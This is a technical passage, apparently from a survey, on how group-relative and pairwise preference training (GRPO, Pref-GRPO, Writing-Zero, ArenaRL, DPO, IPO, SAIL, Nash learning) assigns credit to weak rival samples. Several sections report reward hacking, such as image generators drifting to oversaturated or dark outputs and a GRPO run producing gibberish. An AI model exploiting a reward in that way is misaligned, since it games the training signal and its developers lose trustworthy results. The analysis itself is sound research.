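The derivation assumed that P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) sum to one. This can fail if the judge favors the response it reads first. Suppose the judge behaves as if it added 0.5 to the first response's score, and the training code always shows the sample before the rival. If the two responses are equally good, the first wins 62.2% of the time. The good response shown first beats the bad one with probability 0.818, and the bad one shown first beats the good one with probability 0.378, so the two probabilities sum to 1.196 instead of 1.

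The policy's win rate against itself is now above one half, and it also depends on what the policy writes:

$$J(p,p) = 0.622 - 0.050\,p(1-p)$$

The first position's average win rate is highest, at 0.622, when the policy always writes the good response or always writes the bad one, and falls to its lowest value, 0.610, when the policy writes them equally often. It falls because, in a mixed pair, putting the worse response first lowers that position's win rate by 0.245, while putting the better one first raises it by only 0.195.

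The two partial derivatives therefore no longer cancel. If the policy writes the good response 30% of the time, the derivative for better samples is +0.210 and the derivative for better rivals is −0.230. Shared credit uses their sum, −0.020, so it would slowly push this policy towards writing only bad responses. At 70%, the sum would be +0.020 and the policy would move towards writing only good ones. Under this rule, the biased judge rewards uniform output equally whether it is good or bad.

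First-only and own-result credit still push towards good responses in both cases. The bonus depends only on position, so a better response still has a better chance of winning in either position. The bonus affects the sample in the same way as taking 0.5 off the rival's score, so a strong bias weakens the signal just as a weak rival does. With a bonus of 5.5, a rival that scores 0.5 is as easy to beat as one that scores −5, and the difference between the good and bad responses falls from 0.245 to 0.004.

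A baseline for each position, like the one *GameSmith* uses for each seat, would reduce the noise from this bias. It wouldn't fix shared credit, because the expected update would stay the same.

Christiano notes in his post that one can always make a comparison antisymmetric, which restores the original assumption. Here that means judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results. In the example, the good response then beats the bad one with probability 0.720 and loses with probability 0.280, so the probabilities sum to one again. The policy's win rate against itself returns to one half whatever it writes. This requires two judgements per pair. Showing each pair once in a random order gives the same result on average, with more noise.

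## What changes when a group of samples is ranked against itself?

In the examples so far, a weak response affected only one comparison. Many training runs now draw a group of responses to each prompt, often 8 or 16, and judge each response against all the others. One weak response can then raise the advantages of the other 7 or 15.

### How GRPO scores a group

GRPO samples G responses to a prompt, gives each one a reward rᵢ, and computes its advantage as

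$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here r̄ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation. Some developers skip dividing by σ, as Baldo and colleagues did in their counselling and story-writing runs.

Suppose a model answers a maths problem eight times, and a program gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If four answers pass, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and each pass has an advantage of 1. If only one passes, the mean is 0.125, the standard deviation is 0.33, and the pass has an advantage of √7, about 2.65. The same correct answer has a larger advantage in the second case because the other seven answers failed.

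### The group mean

The mean r̄ includes the sample's own reward, so it isn't quite the independent baseline that the earlier argument about RLOO requires. Separating out the sample's own reward gives

$$r_i - \bar r = \frac{G-1}{G}\,\big(r_i - \bar r_{-i}\big)$$

where r̄₋ᵢ is the average reward of the other samples. The bracket on the right is the RLOO advantage. Including a sample's own reward in the mean therefore only multiplies the update by (G − 1)/G, which is 7/8 for eight samples and 1/2 for two. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) notes that the learning rate absorbs this factor in practice. *Dr. Kernel* (2026), which trains models to write GPU code over several turns, derives the same shrinkage for each turn.

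As with RLOO, a weak groupmate's effect on the others therefore cancels on average, provided that the policy draws the samples independently. (This would fail if the samples could read or influence each other while the model was writing them.)

The update can also be split into pairs. Without the division by σ, it equals

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i<j}\big(r_i - r_j\big)\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_i) - \nabla\log\pi(y_j)\big)$$

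For two samples, this is Wu and colleagues' formula. A lower score for B makes the pair push A up harder and B down harder by the same amount. Statisticians call an average over all pairs like this a second-order U-statistic, and *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses GRPO's gradient in these terms. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the same connection to work out which group size gives the least error for a fixed total number of samples.

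### What the standard deviation adds

Unlike the mean, the standard deviation changes how strongly different groups count. The table shows this for eight pass/fail samples.

| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail | Advantage of a pass without dividing by σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.125 |

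*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that, in a group of eight with one passing response, not dividing by the group's standard deviation cuts that response's advantage by nearly a factor of three. In every row, passing responses have positive advantages and failing ones have negative advantages. Failing responses in the group make the update for a passing response larger but never reverse it, and their own probability always falls.

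With pass/fail rewards, the division doesn't change the average direction of the update on a given prompt either. If k of the G samples pass, the expected update is √(k(G − k)) times the difference between the average gradient of passing responses and that of failing ones. Moving in the direction of this difference raises the pass rate p. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the division in very large groups amounts to maximising 2 arcsin √p instead of p. The slope of that function is 3.3 when the policy passes 10% of the time and 2 when it passes half the time, so steps can be larger when the policy fails more often, but they are always towards a higher pass rate.

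*From Absolute to Relative* (2026) describes how, with graded scores, one extreme score can shift the mean so far that other samples get advantages of the wrong sign. Suppose that four responses score 1, three score 0, and one is gibberish that scores −20. The mean is −2, and the advantages are +0.44 for the good responses, +0.29 for the poor ones and −2.64 for the gibberish. If the gibberish had instead been another poor response scoring 0, all the poor responses would have had an advantage of −1.

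With the gibberish in the group, the code therefore reinforces poor responses. The gibberish also shrinks the gap between good and poor responses from 2 to about 0.15, so the policy learns much less about which is better. If the other seven scores stay fixed, raising a response's score never lowers its advantage, which can approach but not exceed √(G − 1). Since the policy draws the other seven responses independently, a response with a higher score never has a lower expected advantage than one with a lower score.

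This reasoning assumes that a given response always gets the same score. *REINFORCE++* (2025) proves that the normalised advantage is biased in any finite group, and *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) examines a case where the bias matters, in which a model forecasts uncertain events. Say an event happens 70% of the time, and half the samples in each group forecast 70% while the other half forecast 90%. The 70% forecast has the lower squared error on average, because the 90% forecast does slightly better when the event happens and much worse when it doesn't. Dividing by σ makes those two gaps the same size. Since the 90% forecast wins in 70% of groups, training then reinforces it. This fault, which the RLOO advantage avoids, favours overconfident forecasts but doesn't give a weak sample any credit for being weak.

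### Dropping groups with no spread

If all eight samples pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero. At a pass rate of 90%, this happens in 43% of groups. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, therefore draws extra prompts and discards those whose samples all pass or all fail.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that averages taken over the remaining groups are biased. In the example with a 90% pass rate, and without dividing by σ, a pass has an average advantage of 0.09 across all groups but 0.17 in the groups that remain. Discarding groups doesn't change the direction of the update on that prompt, because those groups would have contributed nothing. A single failure can keep a prompt in the batch, which lets the passing answers gain probability while the failing answer loses it.

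### Win rates within the group

So far, each response's reward has depended only on its own text. *Pref-GRPO* instead uses the response's win rate within its group. For each prompt, the image generator FLUX.1-dev produces eight images, and a preference model picks the better image in each of the 28 pairs. An image's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. The code then standardises these rewards as GRPO does.

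In a group of eight images, each image's reward is its win rate against the other seven, so each comparison counts for 1/7. If image C used to beat image A and now loses to it, A's win rate rises by 0.14 and C's falls by the same amount. If C was already losing to A, making C worse doesn't change A's win rate. When the preferences form a consistent ranking, the eight advantages are always ±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22, however good or bad the images are.

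Gao and colleagues give a general formula for rewards that depend on the group. In a group of G responses, GRPO's expected update credits each response with its own expected reward, minus 1/(G − 1) times the total expected reward of its groupmates. A response can therefore gain credit by lowering its groupmates' rewards. With win rates, the group's total is fixed, so lowering the groupmates' total is the same as raising the response's own win rate. The mean win rate in every group is one half, so subtracting it only subtracts a constant. Gao and colleagues class the method as harmless on its own. If developers added another reward that depended only on the response itself, the win rate would count for 8/7 of its intended weight in a group of eight.

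Pref-GRPO introduced win rates to reduce reward hacking. In its experiments, training on scores from the reward model HPSv2 kept raising those scores, but the images became oversaturated and their quality collapsed at around step 160. Training on another reward model, UnifiedReward, made the images unnaturally dark. The paper attributes this reward hacking to an "illusory advantage". Images from one prompt often get nearly equal scores, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns trivial gaps into large advantages. If half the images score 0.80 and half score 0.81, their advantages are ±1, the same as for scores of 0 and 1.

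The original model scored 61.30 on the researchers' own benchmark. Training on HPSv2 lowered the score to 58.77, while training on UnifiedReward raised it to 63.62 and Pref-GRPO raised it to 69.46. Converting UnifiedReward's scores into win rates, without changing the reward model, greatly reduced the drift towards dark images, which is good evidence that the form of the reward matters. But it raised the benchmark score only to 64.32, so most of Pref-GRPO's gain seems to come from its different judge.

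The explanation is also incomplete. After standardisation, win rates have the same spread as any other reward, and a tiny difference between two images still counts as a full win. Win rates do discard the size of each gap, which limits how much one extreme score can distort the group. They were also fairly robust to judge errors, as flipping 10% of the comparisons at random lowered the benchmark score only to 67.92.

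### One sample as the reference for the rest

Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation in large groups. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead picks one response at random from the group as a reference and compares all the others with it. The judge is a language model that writes a critique of two responses and scores each from 0 to 10. A response gets an advantage of +1 if it scores higher than the reference and −1 otherwise. The calculation uses no mean or standard deviation.

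The reference's quality therefore affects every other response's reward, while the remaining responses don't affect each other's rewards. If the reference is gibberish, all the others get +1, including the poor ones. If it is the best in the group, they all get −1. Because the choice of reference is random and independent of the other responses, these errors average out, but they would make individual updates very noisy.

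Jia and colleagues reduce the problem by dropping prompts with lopsided results. They average the advantages in the group and discard the prompt if the absolute value of that average exceeds 0.6. In a group of 16, this leaves prompts where between 4 and 12 responses beat the reference. If the judge ranked all 16 consistently, 7 of the 16 possible references would get the prompt dropped (counting the reference as failing to beat itself). A gibberish reference would normally be one of those 7, so the policy would not be trained on the wins against it.

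They trained Qwen3-32B-Base this way on Chinese writing tasks and compared the result with GRPO training that used a Bradley–Terry reward model. They used a separate reward model to judge responses on the test set.

| Model | Test-set score | Mean response length | Mean length of self-justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.23 | not reported | not reported |
| GRPO with reward model | 2.83 | 1872 | 417 |
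| Comparison with a random reference | 3.84 | 1292 | 58 |

During the GRPO run, some responses became gibberish, which Jia and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. As in the runs by Baldo and colleagues, the reward model scored each response separately, so the gibberish wasn't helping other samples win.

The comparison changed both the judge and the algorithm, so it doesn't show which change helped. Human raters saw a smaller difference between versions trained from an already fine-tuned model. Over 166 prompts, they preferred the reference-based version 28 times and the GRPO version 18 times, with 120 ties. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

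### Tournaments

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) rank the whole group with a tournament. They train agents to plan trips or do research with tools, and their judge reads each agent's reasoning and tool calls as well as its answer. The judge compares each pair in both orders and adds the scores. They tried five forms of tournament on travel planning with groups of eight. The last column shows how often judges preferred the trained model's output to that of strong commercial models, excluding ties. Before this training, the model scored 16.4% on this measure.

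| Tournament | How it ranks the samples | Comparisons for 8 samples | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | Compares each sample with the model's most predictable output | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss | Matches samples with equal records for three rounds | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | Removes a sample after two losses | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | Uses the anchor to set the bracket, then removes a sample after one loss | 14 | 32.5% |
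| Round-robin | Compares every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

The code converts each rank into a reward, from 1 for the best sample to 0 for the worst, then standardises the rewards. The total reward is again fixed. When preferences are consistent, a round-robin gives the same advantages as Pref-GRPO.

In forms that use fewer comparisons, a sample's rank also depends on which rivals it meets. In an elimination bracket, a mediocre plan can advance because its first opponent was terrible, while a good plan is eliminated early by the best one. Seeding makes this less likely by pairing the strongest sample with the weakest. The Swiss form breaks ties by adding up the wins of each sample's past opponents, so a rival's wins against others can raise a sample's rank. In all these cases, luck in the draw adds noise to a sample's reward, but losing still lowers a rival's rank.

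In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues report 41.8% on travel planning for seeded single elimination and 16.4% for GRPO with individual scores. The judge read only the final answers in the GRPO run, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the tournament. The comparison between tournaments is cleaner and suggests that more accurate rankings generally lead to better training.

### Rewarding what a sample adds to the set

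Sometimes developers care about a set of responses as a whole, such as when they plan to draw k answers and keep the best, or when they want ten varied suggestions. The total reward is then no longer fixed, and samples can raise each other's rewards.

Suppose a program checks k answers to a problem and the reward is 1 if at least one passes. If every sample receives this shared reward, GRPO's advantages are all zero because the rewards in the group are equal. The usual remedy is to credit each sample with what it adds to the group's reward. For example, if four stories score 8, 6, 5 and 2 and the group's reward is the best score, removing the top story would lower the reward from 8 to 6, so that story is credited with 2 and the others with 0.

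If the second story had scored 3 instead of 6, the top story would have added 3. A weak sample again raises another sample's credit, but it gets none of that credit itself. A set scoring 8, 1, 1 and 1 is worth as much as one scoring 8, 7, 7 and 7, so this objective neither penalizes nor rewards the bad samples in a set. A policy that wrote bad stories more often would still do worse, because fewer of its samples would have a chance of being the best.

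Gao and colleagues generalise this method as Team-GRPO, which credits each response in proportion to the change it makes to the group's mean reward. They show that Team-GRPO follows the true gradient of the group's expected reward, and that several published methods for best-of-k training are special cases of it.

The criticism that ordinary GRPO gives a response too little credit for helping its groupmates applies most clearly to rewards for variety. Suppose two responses are equally good and both receive a bonus for being different. Subtracting the mean removes the bonus, so each gets an advantage of zero, just as two copies of one good response would. In larger groups, a distinctive response raises its groupmates' bonuses as well as its own, which raises the mean that GRPO subtracts from its reward. With four samples, the bonus has a third of its proper weight, and with eight it has three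 sevenths.

Gao and colleagues tested this by training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to answer survey questions as a random adult from a given country. The reward favoured matching the real distribution of answers. With two samples per question, GRPO made the model give the majority answer nearly every time, and the squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. Team-GRPO lowered the error to 0.08. With eight samples, GRPO's error was still 0.18.

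They also trained the model on open-ended requests with a reward that combined quality and variety, again with two samples per prompt.

| Training | Distinct answers out of 10 | Quality of a single response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.33 | 7.58 |
| GRPO | 2.65 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO | 4.56 | 8.51 |

When asked for a random prime number between 1 and 50, the GRPO model answered 23 in seven of ten samples, while the Team-GRPO model named six different primes. GRPO's faulty credit assignment had made the responses repetitive, but individual responses were better on average than before training.

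## Does optimising on the policy's own pairs pay for a bad loser?

The training methods covered so far turn a comparison into a reward and then use a policy gradient to act on it. DPO skips the reward and adjusts the probabilities of the winner and the loser directly. Its loss for one judged pair is

$$-\log\sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

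where y_w is the winner and y_l the loser. The margin m measures how far the policy has moved from the loser towards the winner, relative to the reference model. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, uses the same margin but gives it a target:

$$\Big(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

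At the start of training, the margin m is usually 0 and the DPO loss is 0.693. Increasing m always lowers the DPO loss, but the IPO loss rises again once m passes 1/(2β). With β = 0.1, the IPO target is m = 5, at which the loser is about 148 times less likely relative to the winner than under the reference model.

Azar and colleagues added the target because DPO's penalty for leaving the reference model can have no effect. If the judges always pick A over B, the policy that minimises the DPO loss gives B zero probability, whatever the value of β. Small datasets are often this one-sided by chance. If judges pick A 80% of the time, three judgements will all favour A about half the time.

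Both losses depend on the loser only through its probability. Suppose the starch answer falls from 20% of the policy's output to 10%, and the dry-air answer falls from 20% to 2%. The margin rises to log 5, or 1.6, and with β = 0.1 the DPO loss drops from 0.693 to 0.616. With a fixed dataset, the policy can't change which losers appear in the pairs, so it can't lower its loss by making them worse.

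### Where does the lost probability go?

In that example the two answers together lost 28 percentage points to other responses. Lambert also describes the drop in the winner's probability, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the winner, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

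Their simplest experiment used prompts that contain a statement and ask whether the model agrees, with single-token answers. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table gives some of the largest falls during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preference trained | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
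| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | other forms of No; Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other forms of No; Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of Sure; Maybe, No, Never |

The cause is overlap between the winner and the loser. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of their log-probabilities. After one small DPO step, the change in the winner's log-probability is proportional to

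$$\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\cdot g_l$$

If the winner's and loser's gradients overlap enough, lowering the loser's probability also lowers the winner's. Tokens that appear in none of the training pairs can then gain probability. For example, if the model represents "Never" as a slightly stronger negative than "No", a step from "Never" towards "No" is also a small step towards "Yes".

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure the overlap with a score based on the model's internal representations of the two responses. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4% as probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with the highest overlap scores prevented this, and worked better than adding an ordinary fine-tuning term to the loss.

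Here preference training made the policy's responses worse because changing the probability of one response also changes the probability of others. The harmful answers did nothing to lower the loss, which would have been the same if the probability had gone to politely worded refusals.

Later work examines this spread more closely. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one gradient step on a single pair barely changed the likelihood of an unrelated answer but raised that of a semantically similar one. According to *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the loser's lost probability can go mainly to the winner if the winner starts out more likely than the alternatives, though this also depends on how similar the gradients are. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of the displacement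 to a few outlier tokens whose probabilities collapse. When its regularisation term was added to DPO, responses chosen by the judges stayed about as likely as before training.

The problem is not solved. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes DPO's tendency to take the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses to zero, and looks for losses that avoid it. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that maths and reasoning are especially vulnerable because only a few responses are correct. Most of the responses that could gain the lost probability are therefore wrong.

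### Drawing both responses from the current policy

In online training the policy generates the losing responses, whereas it has no control over them in a fixed dataset. Calandriello and colleagues built online versions of DPO and IPO in which the policy generates two new responses to each prompt. A preference model then estimates the probability p that the first is better. The code computes the loss twice, once with each response as the winner, and weights the two results by p and 1 − p.

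The policy's weights now affect the loss through both the margin of a given pair and which pairs appear. Calandriello and colleagues put a stop-gradient on the sampling, so the update changes the margin but treats the distribution of pairs as fixed. A policy that wrote easy losers might have a lower loss, but the update wouldn't push it to write more of them.

Expanding the square in the IPO loss, multiplying by β and dropping the constant gives

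$$-\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} + \beta m^2$$

The first term raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's with equal weight. This is own-result credit, which was harmless for win rates. The second term pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

Proposition 4.2 of their paper shows that the expected gradient of online IPO points in the same direction as the self-play update. That update raises the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself, minus the usual penalty. Online IPO therefore also lacks the derivative that would reward weakening the opponent.

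Proposition 4.1 identifies where training settles. The minimiser of the online IPO loss is the Nash equilibrium of the game in which two policies compete for win rate and each pays a penalty for leaving the reference model. At that point,

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(P(y \succ \pi)/\beta\big)$$

The policy appears on both sides because the rival responses are also its own. Munos and colleagues seek the same kind of equilibrium with Nash learning.

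Online DPO usually settles at a different policy from online IPO. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the ordinary RLHF optimum is a stationary point of online DPO, as it is for DPO on a fixed dataset. Suppose a good response scores 4 points more than a bad one, the reference model produces each half the time, and β = 1. Online DPO settles at 98.2% good responses and online IPO at 61.8%. IPO's figure is lower because it optimises the win rate, which can't exceed 1, so the penalty for departing from the reference model counts for more at the same β.

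Calandriello and colleagues tested the online methods on summarising news articles. They trained policies with 770 million parameters for up to 30,000 steps, using a 3-billion-parameter preference model, and had PaLM 2 compare the results of each pair of training runs on 2,000 prompts.

| Opponent of online IPO | Online IPO preferred |
|---|---|
| IPO with samples from a mixture of the current and reference policies | 51.5% |
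| Online DPO | 60.8% |
| SLiC, a related pairwise loss, trained online | 60.8% |
| Policy-gradient version of Nash learning | 62.1% |
| Policy gradient on a reward model | 79.1% |

The first difference is within the variation between runs. The last probably overstates IPO's advantage, because the researchers chose the other methods' checkpoints and settings by how well they did against that same reward-model policy. The experiment covers one task and small models, but it shows that a policy can train on its own losing responses and still produce summaries that a separate judge prefers. All the online pairwise losses in the comparison used the stop-gradient, so the experiment doesn't show what happens without one.

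### Differentiating the sampling too

Text consists of discrete tokens, so ordinary backpropagation doesn't pass gradients through the sampling step. Leaving it out is the default, and developers have to add a separate policy-gradient term to include it. The example with two responses and a score gap of 4 shows what such a term would do to online DPO. (The figures below come from direct calculation, not from an experiment.)

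Let q be the share of good responses. With β = 1 and a reference model that writes both responses equally often, the DPO formula predicts that the good response wins with probability q. The judges actually pick it 98.2% of the time. The average loss on a mixed pair, with one good and one bad response, is therefore

$$c(q) = -0.982\log q - 0.018\log(1-q)$$

Two identical responses always have a margin of 0 and a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Mixed pairs appear with frequency 2q(1 − q), so the whole expected loss is

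$$L(q) = 0.693\,\big[1 - 2q(1-q)\big] + 2q(1-q)\,c(q)$$

| Good responses | Mixed pairs | Loss on a mixed pair | Whole expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 76.6% | 35.8% | 0.288 | 0.548 |
| 90% | 18% | 0.145 | 0.594 |
| 98.2% | 3.5% | 0.090 | 0.672 |

With the stop-gradient, the update lowers only the loss on mixed pairs, which is smallest when 98.2% of responses are good. The policy settles there, even though the whole expected loss is lower at 76.6%. If the update also differentiates through the sampling, it minimises the whole expected loss (the last column), and the policy settles at 76.6%, with nearly a quarter of its responses bad.

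Mixed pairs are easy to classify because one response is clearly better, while pairs of identical responses are impossible to classify. The policy produces more of the easy pairs when it writes some bad responses, so this objective rewards it for continuing to write them.

A worse bad response also lowers the minimum expected loss, which is 0.647 when the bad response is 1 point below the good one and 0.548 when it is 4 points below. So a policy that could write either bad response alongside the good one would reach a lower loss by keeping the worse one.

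IPO has the same problem when the gradient includes the policy's effect on which pairs are sampled. In this example with β = 0.1, the stop-gradient version, which ignores that effect, settles at 99.2% good responses, while minimising the whole expected loss gives about 80%.

The expected DPO loss measures how well the policy's probabilities predict the judge's picks. Unlike the two sides' win rates, it has no fixed total, and a policy can lower it by generating pairs whose outcome is easier to predict.

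The last column also shows that the loss can mislead as a measure of progress, since the policy's expected loss rises as its share of good responses improves from 76.6% to 98.2%. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove a related result for DPO in general, that a lower loss does not necessarily mean a higher win rate.

### SAIL and the sampling term

At least one published method, *SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), includes this term on purpose. *SAIL* formulates iterated RLHF as a bilevel problem, one optimisation inside another. The outer problem fits a reward to comparisons, and the inner problem finds the best policy for that reward. That policy generates the responses to compare. DPO's link between rewards and policies reduces the two problems to a single objective, the expected DPO log-likelihood on pairs from the current policy, without a stop-gradient.

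The gradient of this objective has two parts. One is the ordinary DPO gradient, and the other is the expected value of

$$\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w) + \nabla\log\pi(y_l)\big)\,\log\sigma(\beta m)$$

This objective shares credit, since it rewards both the winner and the loser for how well the margin predicts the judge's pick. Ding and colleagues say it favours pairs that are "as diverse as possible" and value it as a way of exploring. But a good response and a bad one also make a diverse pair, and the two-response calculation above uses this same objective.

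In the SAIL paper's experiments, the method did better than DPO on a fixed dataset. GPT-4 compared each trained Llama-3 model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. The DPO model won 39.1% of the time. SAIL with the sampling term and a separate reward model won 47.2%, and a version in which the policy also labelled its own pairs won 50.4%.

These gains don't show that the sampling term helps, because the SAIL runs also used new responses from the policy, which could explain the gains on their own. The researchers also kept the term small. In tests on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the best weights for its gradient were 0.2 to 0.3. When the policy labelled its own pairs, weights above 0.4 could make training unstable.

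The demonstration code in the paper's appendix doesn't match the equation either. It divides the log-likelihood by the response's log-probability and adds the result to the gradient. Both numbers are negative, so their ratio is positive, and the added term raises the probability of both responses. The term in the equation lowers both, and lowers them more when the pair is harder to classify. If the experiments used the code as printed, they didn't test the incentive in the equation.

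More recent papers keep the objective. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) modifies it to guard against errors in the judge's preferences, and sampling still depends on the policy. In *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study whether gradient steps can find the objective's optimum. For a simplified class of policies, their guarantee that the objective has a single peak holds only near the starting policy.

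The two-response example shows how this can go wrong further away. If fewer than about 15% of the responses are good, the policy's probabilities rank the two responses so badly that pairs with one good and one bad response have a higher loss than identical pairs. Following the full gradient then makes the good response even rarer, until the policy produces only the bad one. By contrast, Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a single optimum when the sampling is fixed and covers every response the reference model can produce.

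The 2026 convergence paper adds a penalty on policies that rarely write what a reference policy writes often, and reports better results than plain SAIL on simulated robots and language models. In the two-response example, a large enough penalty would rule out the collapse into only bad responses. But the reference policy writes bad responses half the time, so the penalty would also move the optimum from 76.6% further towards 50%. The penalty makes the objective easier to optimise but doesn't remove the reward for keeping a bad response.

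### Choosing the best and worst of several samples

Many developers generate several responses to a prompt, score each one, and pair the highest with the lowest, rather than pairing two random samples. *As Simple as Fine-Tuning* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes this usual method. The datasets in its experiments used five responses per prompt, scored by a reward model.

This recipe doesn't by itself favour prompts with a wide spread of quality. Each prompt contributes one pair, and the DPO loss ignores the size of the score gap. Those prompts would count for more only if developers also discarded pairs with small gaps. Even then, the update would lower the probability of the bad response that kept the prompt in the data, as with DAPO's filter.

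A wide spread may still help indirectly. The label is more likely to be right when the scores are far apart. Very different texts also usually have less overlapping gradients, so lowering the loser's probability is less likely to lower the winner's.

Selection concentrates the updates on the extremes. If the judge ranks responses consistently, a response better than 90% of what the policy writes has a 66% chance of being the best in a group of five and a 0.01% chance of being the worst. A median response has a 6% chance of each, so its expected push is roughly zero. A response worse than 90% of the policy's output has a 66% chance of being the loser. The worse a response is, the more likely it is to be pushed down.

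The DPO gradient raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's with the same coefficient, βσ(−βm). This coefficient shrinks as the margin grows, which keeps the loser's log-probability from falling without limit. Mao and colleagues explain that this matters because a loss that simply lowers a token's log-probability has a larger gradient on the token's raw score as the token becomes less probable. The log-probability then falls faster, and the model can collapse.

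The coefficient falls only slightly when the two responses are nearly identical, which is common in maths. In one of their examples, the right and wrong answers differ in a single token, to which the policy gives probabilities of 80% and 5%. If the reference model gave the two tokens equal probability, the margin is 2.8. With β = 0.1, this lowers the coefficient only from 0.050 to 0.043, even though the policy already strongly favours the right answer. Their own loss treats each response separately and pushes a rejected token down less as its probability falls below the reference model's. In their tests, it did about as well as the best pairwise methods on general questions and lost less reasoning ability.

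A very bad sample can still help another sample in its group by replacing it as the loser. If five responses score 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the update pushes down the one that scores 1. If the response that scored 3 had been gibberish instead, the update would push down the gibberish, and the response scoring 1 would get no direct push. But this also makes the gibberish rarer, so the response scoring 1 is more often the worst in its group again.

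## Does a weak opponent help in Nash learning and self-play?

Online IPO settles at the Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, and several other methods look for such an equilibrium on purpose. In the version that Munos and colleagues use, one player chooses a policy π and the other chooses a policy π′. The payoffs are the two win rates, P(π ≻ π′) and P(π′ ≻ π), which sum to one, so this is a constant-sum game. The goal is the policy

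$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

The minimum scores a policy by its win rate against the opponent that is hardest for it to beat, so winning easily against weak opponents adds nothing. Both players have the same options, so the highest value either can guarantee is one half, and π* wins at least half its comparisons with every other policy.

In the earlier example with one good and one bad response, a player's payoff rises when its opponent gets worse. But each player controls only its own share of good responses, and raising that share always increases its payoff. Both players therefore end up writing only good responses, and each wins half the time.

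Each player would also win half the time if both wrote only bad responses. But either could then raise its win rate to 73.1% by switching to the good response, so this is not an equilibrium.

The same reasoning limits which responses an equilibrium policy π* can produce. No response can win more than half its comparisons with π*, because a player would then switch to it. Since π* wins exactly half its comparisons with itself on average, every response it produces must also win exactly half. Gibberish that loses to everything else 99% of the time wins far less than half, so π* never produces it. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, π* can produce only the highest-scoring response.

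### When preferences form a cycle

With cyclic preferences, unlike under Bradley–Terry, the best reply depends on the opponent. The table uses the earlier cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time.

| Opponent writes | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| only A | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| only B | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| only C | 30% | 70% | 50% |
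| C 80%, A and B 10% each | 36% | 64% | 50% |
| all three equally often | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A player who always writes B would do better if the opponent wrote more C, but the opponent would do better writing A. The even mixture is the only equilibrium, because only there can neither player improve by switching.

Munos and colleagues show how differently a reward model can treat such a case. They make their three equal-sized groups of judges slightly unequal, say 31.3%, 34.3% and 34.3%. The reward model then scores response 1 slightly above the others, so the policy that maximises the score (with no penalty) writes only response 1. If the first group is slightly larger than the others, the best policy writes only response 2. The equilibrium policy barely changes. It writes the three responses 34.3%, 34.3% and 31.3% of the time in the first case, and each close to a third of the time in the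 second.

### When the highest score doesn't win most often

Maximizing score and maximizing win rate can lead to different policies even when Bradley–Terry holds exactly, if the policy can't choose its responses freely. Munos and colleagues give three responses the scores 0, log 9 (about 2.2) and log 2 (about 0.7). Response 2 wins 90% of the time against response 1 and 82% against response 3, and response 3 wins 67% of the time against response 1. An unconstrained policy should always write response 2.

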